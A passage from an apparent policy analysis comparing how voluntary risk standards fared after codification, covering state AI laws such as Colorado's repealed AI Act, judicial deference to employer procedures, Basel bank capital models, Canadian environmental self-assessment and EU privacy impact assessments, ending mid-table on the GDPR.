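Weaker versions leave the court some discretion. An affirmative defence protects a defendant who can prove that it followed the standard. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that a firm complied until the other side shows otherwise. Washington state's bill HB 2157 would require courts to presume compliance for firms that follow the AI RMF or ISO 42001. New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate further standards. Most such bills leave open which standards qualify.

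Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first American law to require "deployers", companies that use AI for important decisions about people, to run a risk management programme aligned with the AI RMF, ISO 42001 or a similar framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the programme also protected deployers, who could use it to show that they had taken reasonable care.

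That duty was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. It keeps transparency and record-keeping duties but drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programmes. It also drops the affirmative defences, which matter less without those duties.

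Colorado's legislature adopted the replacement "nearly verbatim" from a proposal by the governor's working group, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. LawFuel reported votes of 57–6 and 34–1. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the change to criticism that the old duties would stifle innovation. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC objected that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements.

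The other four state laws that Fryc describes are still on the books, though New York's has not taken effect yet. Texas and Montana passed theirs in 2025, and neither legislature has had a regular session since. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, gives the dates for California and New York.

| Law | Role of the outside standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
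| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Deployers must follow one; following one is also a defence | Replaced before it took effect |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Following one is an affirmative defence | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must disclose whether and how far they use any | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers must disclose how they handle them | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
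| Montana SB 212 | Deployers of AI in critical infrastructure must consider them in a risk management framework | Enacted in 2025 |

Texas is therefore the only one of the five where following a voluntary AI standard now gives a firm a defence under the statute. Bills from 2026 in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would create further safe harbours, protecting developers from product liability claims if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practices.

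Colorado's legislators gave a voluntary standard legal force and removed the duty altogether two years later, though anyone could still use the standard. This sequence fits neither entrenchment nor strengthening.

### When judges accept firms' procedures as proof

Courts can create something close to a safe harbour that no legislature has voted for. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates partly shape what it means. Her evidence comes from American employment law, where the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left unclear what they had to do to comply.

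Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) describe this process in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. Employers who are unsure what the law demands set up equal opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures to show that they take it seriously. Other employers do the same until these structures seem a normal part of a well-run organisation. Managers also reinterpret the law in their own terms, for instance by treating racism as a personality conflict or counting different styles of dress as diversity.

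Employment lawyers then tell their clients that the structures will protect them, and make the same argument in court. Some employees come to believe it and don't sue. Most federal judges have held senior positions in organisations, and they begin to see a grievance procedure as a sign that an employer is fair. When employers win on this basis, others have more reason to adopt the same structures, whether or not they work.

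Some employer measures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which binding goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and similar programmes did little. According to the theory, judges often don't check whether the measures before them are the kind that work. The review *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) says that Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law* combines these steps into a single account of how employers' responses to civil rights law can undermine it.

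In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They sorted about 51,000 district and appeal court opinions from the legal database Westlaw by date and took every fiftieth, replacing any that did not decide a discrimination claim on its merits. For each of 45 types of structure, law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded whether the judge mentioned it, considered it relevant to the question of discrimination, and deferred to it.

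Deference meant the judge took the structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Krieger and colleagues give the example of *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a harassment case from 2000. The employer's policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

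District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it occurred in almost 30% of opinions. Judges were most likely to defer when employees had little power and when the ruling depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent.

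The 2015 paper analyzed who won in the same opinions. For each structure that a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, after controlling for the type of case, the judge's politics and other factors. The drop was only slightly larger when the judge examined a structure and found it adequate. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and found adequate.

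These figures do not show that deference caused employers to win, because Krieger and colleagues could see only what judges wrote. A judge who had already decided for the employer might have cited the grievance procedure to support the ruling. The researchers have two reasons for doubting that this fully explains the link between deference and employer wins. The link was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also about as strong when employers asked for judgment without a trial in cases about intent, where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

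The sample also leaves out disputes that settled or never reached court, and it ends in 1999. The coding records whether a judge examined a structure, so it doesn't measure how often employers actually discriminated. The rise in deference also doesn't prove that judges became more trusting. As more employers adopted grievance procedures, judges had more of them to cite, so deference would have risen even if judges were no more willing to defer than before.

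In Edelman's case, firms developed their procedures after the law was passed. Her findings are therefore relevant to what happens after codification, when a vague duty can weaken without any change to the statute. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is likely to appear where firms have a duty to assess their own risks, because a judge may find it much easier to recognise a thorough-looking document than a sound judgement about risk.

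### Banks' internal models

Banking provides a longer record of what happens when a law adopts firms' own risk assessments. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum standards that its members put into national rules. The main standard is a minimum level of capital, the shareholders' money and similar funding that absorbs a bank's losses. Since the 1988 accord, that minimum has been 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

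In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Banks wanted to use the models they had built for themselves. *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), published by the committee, describes the revised proposal of 1995 as a response to "the industry's request". The final amendment of January 1996 let banks choose between the formula and their own models, and members had until the end of 1997 to apply it. US regulators went further and required every bank with significant market risk to use its own model, according to the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996).

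The models estimate "value-at-risk", which under the 1996 rules was the loss a bank should expect to exceed over ten trading days only 1% of the time. The bank had to hold capital equal to the previous day's figure or three times the average of the last 60 days, whichever was higher. If the average was $10 million and the latest figure was $12 million, the bank needed $30 million in capital.

Many banks objected to the multiplier of three, and some said their models were too precise to need one. The committee kept it, noting that extreme price movements are more common than many models assume and that the past is not always a good guide. It also required supervisors to compare the models' predictions with actual results and raise the multiplier for banks whose models did badly. A bank's own estimate could not reduce the charge for risk specific to individual securities below half of what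 the standard formula gave.

The 1996 amendment therefore required more than the banks wanted, including an explicit capital requirement for market risk. In that respect it seems to have strengthened the rules. Hellwig and Staub (1996), in *Panel Discussion*, pointed out that until then banks had used their models only to understand and manage their own risks. They warned that once the models determined how much capital a bank needed, regulators had to worry about manipulation. Banks still had a reason to estimate their risks accurately, but they now also had a reason to underestimate them.

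The next revision, Basel II in 2004, extended the use of banks' own methods to other kinds of risk. When the financial crisis came, weaknesses in the rules had left banks' trading activities "materially undercapitalised", according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Revised market risk framework* (2017). The Basel Committee writes in its own history that many people lost faith in the capital ratios banks reported, and that its analyses found a worrying degree of variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. It has also acknowledged that the incentive Hellwig and Staub described exists and that banks cannot model some assets reliably.

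The Basel Committee tightened some trading rules in July 2009 and agreed a new market risk framework in 2016. Its *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) then announced an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the amount given by the standard formulas, even if the bank's own models give less. If the formulas give $100 billion and the models give $60 billion, the bank must count $72.5 billion. The 8% minimum then requires $5.8 billion of capital, compared with $4.8 billion without the floor. The 2017 reforms also ended the use of banks' own models for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud and system failures.

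The method of letting a bank's own model determine its capital became more entrenched than any particular level of capital. Nearly 22 years passed between the 1996 amendment and the agreement on a general floor. From the start, the committee had reserved the right to change its requirements, so a lack of formal power does not explain the delay. It took a global financial crisis to discredit the models, and then about nine years to agree on the full set of limits. The crisis does not prove that the standard formula would have done better, because nobody can observe how banks would have behaved under it.

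Putting the limits into national law has taken longer still. The reforms were due to start in January 2023, but by September 2025 the output floor was in effect in about 80% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026) reports that the EU has repeatedly postponed the new market risk rules, most recently to January 2027, partly because other major jurisdictions might depart from them. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted adjustments that will apply for the first three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*.

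In March 2026, American regulators proposed making a standard formula the default for market risk. Banks could use their own models only with supervisors' approval, one trading desk at a time, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). This would reverse the 1996 requirement to use banks' own models. However, Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the proposal would not apply the output floor to market risk that banks still model. Britain will phase in its floor until January 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. British banks may keep using their existing market risk models until January 2028, 30 years after the deadline for applying the 1996 amendment. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) explains that this extension is meant to leave time for possible alignment with the American rules.

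## What happened when environmental assessment became binding?

Canada's federal departments assessed the environmental effects of their own projects for about 20 years before a statute required it. The process began in 1973 as a Cabinet policy with no legal force. Courts made it binding in 1989, and Parliament replaced it with an Act that took effect in 1995. Under that Act, departments kept assessing their own projects much as before.

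The process was voluntary only in a limited sense. Cabinet told departments to follow it, so individual departments were not supposed to opt out, but no law required them to comply and nobody outside government could enforce the instruction. A company whose board adopts a safety policy for all its divisions is in a similar position.

### The Cabinet policy of 1973

In June 1972 Cabinet agreed that departments should screen new federal projects for pollution. On 20 December 1973 it widened this into the Environmental Assessment and Review Process, which covered all kinds of environmental harm. Fisheries and Environment Canada's official handbook, *A guide to the Federal Environmental Assessment and Review Process* (1977), explains the steps. The process applied to projects that a federal department started, funded or allowed on federal property, including private ones. The department looked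 for likely harm early in its planning. If it found none it considered significant, it chose the protective measures it thought necessary and went ahead. If it could not tell, it prepared a longer study and then decided. A project went to a panel of experts only if the department itself judged the effects significant.

The panel set out what the department's impact statement had to contain, held public meetings, and advised whether the project should stop, proceed or proceed with conditions. The environment minister and the minister in charge of the project then decided whether to accept the advice and whether to publish it. At first, all but one of the panel's members came from the environment department, and the other came from the department whose project was under review. In February 1977 Cabinet opened the panels to other civil servants and to outsiders. It also began requiring departments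 to send in information on the projects they had assessed without a panel.

The handbook describes the approach as "not prescribed by law" and based on a commitment by ministers. Cabinet invited but did not require regulatory agencies and some Crown corporations (state-owned businesses) to take part.

Canada's federal government could realistically have passed a statute instead of issuing a Cabinet directive. The United States had passed one in 1969, and Ontario did so in 1975. Jeffery (1991), a lawyer who had chaired Ontario's assessment tribunal, writes in *The New Canadian Environmental Assessment Act* that nobody fully understands why the government chose a directive, but he thinks its reliance on self-assessment suggests it wanted to keep its flexibility. Robertson (1989), in *Environmental Impact Assessment in Canada*, a briefing for members of parliament, records the argument of the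 time that a "new and untried" process should stay flexible.

### Who expected the 1984 Order to bind?

In 1979 Parliament made the environment minister responsible for ensuring that new federal projects were assessed early, and empowered the minister to issue guidelines. Cabinet ordered an evaluation of the process in 1983, and the *Environmental Assessment and Review Process (EARP) Guidelines Order* followed in 1984. Robertson attributes the move to the old policy's ad hoc nature and the public's lack of confidence in it.

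The Order was more demanding than the policy. It covered any "proposal" on which the federal government had a decision to make, and it required departments to consider public concerns and the social effects that followed from environmental ones. Panel members had to be free of conflicts of interest and political influence, and ministers had to publish the panels' reports. But the Order also described the process as "a self assessment process" and forbade departments to delegate their initial decisions. A department that found a project's effects "unacceptable" had to change the project or abandon it, which reads like a substantive duty, but the department itself decided what was unacceptable.

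Most people in government did not expect the Order to bind them. Its title described it as guidelines, and the 1979 law provided only that the minister "may" issue guidelines for departments to use. According to Jeffery, the government reasonably assumed that departments would follow the guidelines when they saw fit, and many people outside government were equally unaware that a court might disagree. Yet the Order used "shall" almost everywhere. Officials may have felt free to use such firm language because they thought it had no legal consequences, although no evidence from the drafters confirms this.

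The Canadian Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, brought the first successful challenge. Saskatchewan's government planned two dams, Rafferty and Alameda, in the basin of the Souris River, which flows into North Dakota and then Manitoba. The province had studied the dams' effects within Saskatchewan but not downstream. The federation asked the federal environment minister several times to apply the Order before licensing the dams. His officials advised him that it did not apply, and he issued the licence in June 1988.

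In *Canadian Wildlife Federation Inc. v. Canada (Minister of the Environment)* (1989), the Federal Court cancelled the licence. The minister's lawyers had argued that the project was provincial and a federal assessment would duplicate the province's. The judge replied that a federal assessment would fill gaps, and that the dams would affect about 4,000 acres of federal land, which the officials had not known when they gave their advice. He held that the Order was a regulation, "not a mere description of a policy or programme", so a court could compel the minister to obey it. The appeal court agreed in June 1989, pointing to the Order's repeated use of "shall".

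The ruling led to a good deal of assessment but did not stop the dams. The minister commissioned a first-stage study, decided that nearly all the harm could be avoided, and issued a second licence in August 1989 without appointing a panel. A court ordered him to appoint one. Saskatchewan kept building, and by October 1990, when the panel resigned in protest, the Rafferty dam was almost finished. A Saskatchewan judge then refused a federal request to halt the work and called the federal process "badly flawed".

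A similar dispute in Alberta settled the law. The federal transport minister had approved a dam on the Oldman River without any screening, and the environment and fisheries ministers refused requests to step in. Lower courts disagreed. In *Friends of the Oldman River Society v. Canada* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Order was valid and mandatory, and that it applied wherever a federal department had a regulatory duty relating to a project. The transport minister had such a duty, but the fisheries minister, whom the appeal court had also ordered to comply, did not.

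### From the Order to the Act

The rulings probably hastened a statute that was already under consideration. A royal commission had recommended a statutory basis for environmental assessment in 1985, according to the Government of Canada's *Milestones in the history of assessments*. In September 1987 the environment minister published a discussion paper that raised legislation as an option and tried to address the complaints about self-assessment. Jeffery concludes that the rulings pushed an existing reform to the top of the government's agenda, because there was little point in delaying a statute once courts were enforcing the Order. The government introduced its bill in June 1990, 14 months after the first ruling. Parliament passed it two years later, and it took effect in January 1995, after officials had written the regulations it needed.

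This is evidence for strengthening, at least in timing. Courts could enforce the process only because the government had written it down in a formal order, so the non-statutory regime helped create the conditions for its own replacement. But public concern about the environment was rising in the same years and might have led to a statute anyway.

The Act was a large advance on an Order that ministers had treated as optional. The minister who introduced the bill said it would go "much further than the original Guidelines". But the Act covered less than the Order as the courts had come to read it. It applied to "projects", meaning physical works and activities, whereas a "proposal" under the Order could be any federal initiative. It also dropped the clause that extended the Order to anything affecting an area of federal responsibility, which the Federal Court had relied on in the Saskatchewan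 case. Some dams like the one in that case would still have needed an assessment because they required a federal permit. *Recommendations for Improvements to Bill C-78, the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act*, by West Coast Environmental Law, which had long campaigned for legislation, called the bill "a mixed blessing" for this reason.

| Comparison point | Cabinet policy (1973) | Guidelines Order (1984) | Act (in force 1995) |
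|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The department responsible for the project | The department with a decision to make | The department with a decision to make |
| Trigger | Federal projects, money or property | Any federal decision on a proposal, including one affecting an area of federal responsibility | Physical projects with a federal sponsor, money, land or listed permit |
| Coverage | Environmental effects | Environmental effects, related social effects and public concerns | Adds cumulative effects from several projects |
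| Outside review | An advisory panel, if the department asks for one | An advisory panel, usually at the department's request | An advisory panel or a mediator; the environment minister can also start a review |
| Publication | Ministers may withhold a panel's report | Panel reports and summaries of departments' decisions | A public registry |
| Consequence of a bad result | Ministers decide | Review by a panel, then ministers decide | Review by a panel or mediator, then the department decides |
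| Consequence of a breach | None in law | A court can cancel the approval (from 1989) | A court can cancel the approval; no penalties |

The Act therefore required assessments to cover more than the Order had and let the public see more of them, but it did not change who did the assessing. Jeffery blames Cabinet ministers, who in his account did not want the environment minister or an independent tribunal to constrain projects in their own fields. Ministers had held control over those projects since 1973, and a law taking it away would have needed their support.

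### Self-assessment under the Act

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development found in *Sustainable Development and Environmental Assessment* (2003) that the Act's essential structure differed little from the 1984 guidelines. Self-assessment remained one of the Act's main principles.

Nearly all assessments were screenings, the briefest kind, which the responsible department carried out. In 1998 Emmett, the federal environment commissioner, put the number of screenings at 5,000 a year, compared with about ten large assessments overseen by panels. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency (2000), which administered the Act, reported close to 6,000 assessments a year, 99% of them screenings. Most of the rest were "comprehensive studies", in which departments assessed larger projects at greater length. In evidence to the House of Commons, an official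 described panel reviews as "just a handful a year".

Most federal projects are small, so a high share of screenings doesn't prove failure. A lawyer for an environmental group gave the committee a more informative figure. He believed that in some 30,000 assessments under the Act, a department had found a significant environmental effect only once. He attributed this to incentives, since a department that made such a finding would have to pay for a panel. He gave the count from memory. These figures also all come from after 1995, so they don't show whether panels had been more common under the Order.

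Other evidence suggests that screenings were often weak. The environment commissioner's office examined 187 assessments and reported in 1998 that screenings might miss parts of a project or some of its significant effects, and that departments did too little to check the results afterwards. One witness said the federal assessment of a logging project covering 11 million hectares in northern Manitoba looked only at two bridges. In a quarter of cases in Banff National Park, the parks agency both sponsored and assessed the project. Another witness argued that the agency had a reason to favour projects that brought in visitors, since the government had cut its budget by about 25%.

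Some sponsors deliberately stayed outside the Act. An industry representative told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Environment and Sustainable Development that he had seen developers avoid federal land and money to escape an assessment that might have no clear end. He said the alternatives they chose were acceptable, but perhaps not the best ones for the environment.

The committee also saw an advantage in self-assessment, because departments had to understand the effects of their own decisions. A former official at the agency thought the Act had created a culture of assessment in parts of every major department. Nobody had systematically measured whether assessments improved projects, so the committee could not say whether an independent assessor would have done better. It proposed keeping self-assessment but making it an offence to start a project without an assessment permit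 or in breach of its conditions.

The government had already decided against a deeper change. The Minister of the Environment's *Strengthening Environmental Assessment for Canadians* (2001), the result of a review required by the Act, proposed to keep the basic structure. According to the committee, the review never considered whether self-assessment was limiting the quality of assessments. The 2003 amendments left self-assessment in place.

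The treatment of Crown corporations also changed slowly. In 1973, Cabinet only invited some of them to take part. The Order covered those on a government list only if they had a policy of following it. The Act still gave them a blanket exemption until the committee used the 2003 amendments to end it. This concession from the voluntary phase lasted 30 years, including eight under a statute, which fits the definition of entrenchment well.

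### How departments lost most of their role

In July 2010 Parliament moved responsibility for most of the comprehensive studies from departments to the agency. In 2012 it replaced the whole Act through a broad economic bill. The new Act covered only projects that the government designated by regulation or ministerial order. The agency or a specialist energy or nuclear regulator assessed these projects, and sponsors had to obey any conditions attached to the decision. The 2019 Impact Assessment Act put the agency in charge of all reviews of designated projects and extended those reviews to health, social and economic effects.

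Departments lost control of the assessment of most major projects almost 39 years after the Cabinet policy and 17 years after the first Act came into force. The law became stricter about who does the assessment and what follows a breach, but it required assessments for fewer projects, because routine screening of thousands of smaller ones ended at the same time. Self-assessment survived for smaller projects on federal land, where the 2012 and 2019 Acts both left departments to judge whether significant harm was likely.

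In October 2023 a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada advised that the 2019 Act's scheme for designated projects went beyond federal powers, partly because the final decision could depend on matters that belong to the provinces. The court accepted the separate rules for federal land, where departments still assess projects. Parliament amended the Act in June 2024 to focus it on harm within federal jurisdiction.

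A year later, the Building Canada Act allowed Cabinet to list projects as in the national interest. Once a project is listed, the law treats the findings needed for its federal approvals as already made in its favour, so the main decision left is what conditions to set. An assessment can still affect how a listed project is built, but it has much less influence on whether the project goes ahead.

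### Would a mandatory start have made a difference?

The United States is a useful comparison because its process never had a voluntary phase. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, but it let each agency assess its own projects. Jeffery reports that many people considered the act fundamentally flawed because it created no independent body to enforce it, so enforcement fell to the courts. Most reviews are also brief. The White House Council on Environmental Quality has estimated that about 95% of them end with the agency placing the action in a category it has already judged harmless, and that fewer than 1% lead to a full impact statement.

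Canada's voluntary phase therefore cannot explain why departments assessed their own projects, why most reviews were short or why enforcement came through lawsuits. These features may result from something Canada and the United States share, such as departments' reluctance to let others judge their projects. Canada may also have copied some of them, since it designed its process in response to the American one. Starting without a statute did not make self-assessment harder to remove either. Canada took the assessment of most major projects away from departments in 2012, while American agencies still assess their own actions after more than 50 years.

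The two countries differed more in when the courts became involved. American judges were enforcing the 1969 statute by the early 1970s, but Canadian judges first enforced the federal process in 1989, more than 15 years after Cabinet set it up. If Canada would otherwise have copied the American statute in 1973, starting without a statute delayed enforceable duties by about 15 years. No one can know whether Canada would have done so, but Ontario's example makes it plausible.

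Starting with a statute does not guarantee that the duties stay strong either. In February 2025 the White House council announced the withdrawal of its regulations, which had governed how all agencies carried out assessments since the late 1970s. From that April, agencies had to rely on their own procedures. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must give agencies substantial deference over what an assessment covers. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil, and the Court held that the agency that approved it did not have to study the effects of extra drilling and refining elsewhere. Congress had amended the statute in 2023, but neither the withdrawal nor the ruling needed a vote in Congress. Robertson criticised the Canadian Order on similar grounds in 1989, because Cabinet could change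 it at will.

Starting with a statute can produce a more independent process, as it did in Ontario. Under the province's 1975 Act, a decision-making tribunal could hear evidence about a project, and the parties could cross-examine each other's witnesses. But the environment minister could, with Cabinet's approval, exempt projects. Robertson reports that the government used exemptions to prevent action against its own departments and to legitimise projects that had begun improperly, and that critics called the law the "Environmental Exemption Act". Federal review was weaker, but there was no comparable general power to exempt projects within its scope.

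New Zealand also began without a statute. In 1974 its Cabinet adopted procedures under which project sponsors wrote assessment reports and a separate commission audited them. The Resource Management Act 1991 then made assessment part of ordinary applications for planning and environmental permits. Applicants still wrote the assessments, but local councils usually decided whether the project could go ahead. The new duty covered far more private projects than the old procedures had, so starting without a statute did not keep the later law narrow.

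In 1975, Germany's federal government adopted principles for assessing its own measures, and a statute followed in 1990. The statute was mainly a response to a 1985 European directive that required every member state to legislate, whether or not it had tried a voluntary system first. The German principles may have influenced some details, but they cannot explain why the duty became binding or when.

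## What happened when privacy impact assessment became binding?

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. By then, regulators in several countries had published voluntary methods for assessing privacy risks, and companies that used radio tags had negotiated one with Europe's data protection authorities. Article 35 covers much the same ground as these methods, and organisations that break its rules can be fined. But it gives regulators and the public less access to the results than the EU had earlier asked companies to give voluntarily.

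### The first voluntary methods

In a privacy impact assessment, an organisation examines a planned system for threats to people's privacy while the design is still easy to change. *A systematic methodology for privacy impact assessments* (Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel, 2014) dates the practice to the mid-1990s, when it appeared in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand and the United States. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), brought it to Europe with a handbook in 2007.

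No law required anyone to use the handbook, but in 2008 the government told its departments to carry out privacy impact assessments. The previous November, ministers had admitted that Britain's tax authority had lost two discs holding the child benefit records of 25 million people. Like the Canadian Cabinet's 1973 policy, the 2008 requirement was an instruction within government, not a statute.

The handbook treated privacy as covering people's bodies, behaviour and communications as well as their data. Specialists regarded it as a model, but Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel found it hard to use because steps such as "information gathering" and "internal analysis" did not tell staff what to do. They also report that few organisations in Europe carried out assessments and that the private sector had not embraced them, probably because most were voluntary. A law that simply copied the handbook would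 therefore have changed a great deal for most companies.

### Why the Commission left the drafting to industry

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags are small chips with antennas that an electronic reader can detect without contact. Manufacturers and shops use them to track goods. If the tag in a coat still works after the sale, someone could use readers elsewhere to recognise its number and track the wearer unnoticed.

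The European Commission's *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2009) explains why the Commission chose a recommendation on RFID tags instead of proposing a law. A recommendation would be quicker, cheaper and easier to adapt as the technology developed. The Commission also considered having outside bodies certify RFID systems, but preferred to let companies assess their own, mainly because this would build public trust at low cost. It wanted the tags to spread quickly and thought privacy worries were holding them back. Binding rules remained possible if the recommendation did not work. This reasoning resembles the economists' model of delay, in which a regulator waits because firms may solve the problem themselves, although the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already applied to any personal data on the tags.

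The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the implementation of privacy and data protection principles* (2009) asked member states to ensure that, within 12 months, industry worked with civil society groups to write a method for assessing how RFID systems affect privacy. Industry would then submit the method for endorsement to the Article 29 Working Party, where national data protection authorities met. Companies would use the method to assess each system, including whether it could monitor individuals. They would make the assessment available to the national authority at least six weeks before switching the system on, and publish a summary.

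Shops had to deactivate or remove tags at the checkout unless the customer agreed to keep them working. A large exception let a shop leave its tags active if its own assessment found no likely threat to privacy and it offered customers a free and easy way to deactivate them.

### The draft that regulators rejected

Industry representatives delivered their draft on 31 March 2010. GS1, a standards organisation best known for product barcodes, led the companies' work. The informal group set up to discuss the method was mostly industry representatives, with very few people from civil society, according to *Industry proposed RFID Privacy Impact Assessment Framework* (2010) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that took part in the group.

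The *Industry Proposal Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (2010) began with four yes-or-no questions, including whether the system used personal data and whether people would carry the tagged items. A company that answered no to all four needed no report. Other companies had to describe their system, list its safeguards, explain how they informed people about it, and declare whether it was ready for use. For systems with little effect on privacy, "mere checklists" might be enough. The *Industry Proposal* also warned, in its preface, against burdens that would limit European competitiveness.

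The draft's stated purpose was to uncover privacy risks, but it had no step for identifying them. A shop could have reported that it encrypted its customer database and declared its system ready without considering whether a stranger might read the tags in the street.

The Working Party declined to endorse the draft in July 2010. EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2010) reports that the first of its three main objections was the lack of a risk assessment, because nobody can judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing the risks. The Working Party also wanted companies to consider what might happen to tags outside their premises. It wrote that a tag with a unique number counts as personal data once somebody carries it, even if nobody knows the person's name. Its third objection was that the draft did not make deactivation at the checkout the default.

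The EU's network security agency, ENISA (2010), called the draft a very good starting point but similarly thought the drafters had concentrated on the contents of a report and neglected the analysis behind it. It advised them to start from an established risk management method, such as the international standard for information security risks, and to look at the privacy assessments already in use in Britain, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

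### What changed in the revised text

The revised *Privacy and Data Protection Impact Assessment Framework for RFID Applications* (12 January 2011) set out four steps. A clothing shop, for example, would first describe its system and where the data went. It would then list ways the system could threaten privacy, such as strangers tracking customers by their tags, and estimate how likely and how serious each was. Next it would choose controls, such as deactivating tags at the till. Finally it would record its decision and any remaining risks.

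The revised text also asked companies to consult the people affected, where appropriate, and to consider tags that stayed active after customers received them. It took its list of nine things to protect from the 1995 directive and cited the British handbook. The companies had written the procedure, but existing law largely determined what it had to protect.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 9/2011 on the revised Industry Proposal* (2011) endorsed the proposal but disagreed with how it sorted systems by risk. The proposal allowed a short assessment for some systems in which customers would carry tags with unique numbers, although the Working Party thought the data was personal and a full assessment was necessary.

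Some changes made the method less strict. Under the 2010 draft, companies were to submit their reports to the authorities six weeks before using a system. Under the 2011 text, they were to make the reports "available", and member states could decide whether that meant only on request. The 2011 text also dropped a line about giving the people affected a summary or information on the initial analysis. The Article 29 Working Party reminded companies that the Commission's recommendation still called for a published summary.

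The authorities' power to withhold endorsement appears to have mattered considerably. Industry's first attempt lacked the central part, a risk assessment, but within ten months its second attempt included one. The threat of a law on RFID may have helped, but the revisions closely follow the authorities' written objections. WU Vienna, whose researchers took part, described months of tough negotiations among the companies, with European and American firms holding very different views of data protection.

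### How one retailer used the exception

Industry associations and the Commission signed the framework in April 2011. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner responsible, said it set "a good example for other industries", according to the European Commission's *Digital Agenda*.

A month later, a manager from the German retail group Metro told a conference that the company left its tags active after sale and deactivated them on request. It had received only one request, from a data protection group touring a shop. When EDRi asked whether Metro was ignoring the recommendation, he replied that Metro was using the exception because its own assessment had found no likely threat to privacy.

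Metro stated on its website that its tags held only a product number and no personal data. EDRi's *ENDitorial* (2011) pointed out that the authorities had twice rejected that reasoning for unique numbers. EDRi is an interested party and had not seen Metro's assessment, which might have contained better arguments. EDRi called on the authorities to check that companies used the right definition of personal data and to publish the number of reports they received.

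Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Peter Schaar, acknowledged that the authorities might not be able to examine every report, according to EDRi's *New Guidelines to RFID Privacy Impact Assessments*. The recommendation had made an important protection depend on a finding by the company that would have to pay for that protection. This gave companies a conflict of interest similar to the one Canadian departments had faced.

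### The smart-meter template

The EU repeated the exercise with smart electricity meters, which can reveal when people are at home and what appliances they use. In March 2012 the Commission recommended an impact assessment template for them, which was drafted by an expert group of mostly energy industry representatives. In April 2013 the Working Party criticised the draft for confusing risks with threats, failing to match safeguards to particular risks, and containing little specific to smart meters. These complaints resemble those of 2010, so the energy industry had apparently learned little from the earlier industry's experience.

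A revised template followed that year. The Working Party found it much improved but still wanted changes, and in October 2014 the Commission recommended it for a two-year test.

By this stage the expected law was shaping the voluntary method. The Commission published its GDPR proposal in January 2012, two months before the smart-meter recommendation, which defined an impact assessment in almost the same words. Companies that tested the template were in effect practising for a duty that the EU was already negotiating.

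### What Article 35 took over and what it added

The GDPR applies the duty to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It gives three examples of high risk: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions that seriously affect them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) add nine warning signs, including vulnerable people, new technology and combined datasets. Two are normally enough to require an assessment. A hospital's patient database would need one, but a magazine's mailing list probably would not.

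| Comparison point | Industry draft (2010) | Revised framework with the Commission's recommendation (2011) | GDPR (from 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The company running the RFID system | The company running the RFID system | The controller, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one |
| Trigger | Personal data, or tags that people will carry | Personal data, or tags that people will carry | Any use of personal data likely to cause high risk |
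| Coverage | The system and its safeguards | The system, its risks, safeguards and remaining risks | The data use, its necessity and proportionality, its risks and safeguards |
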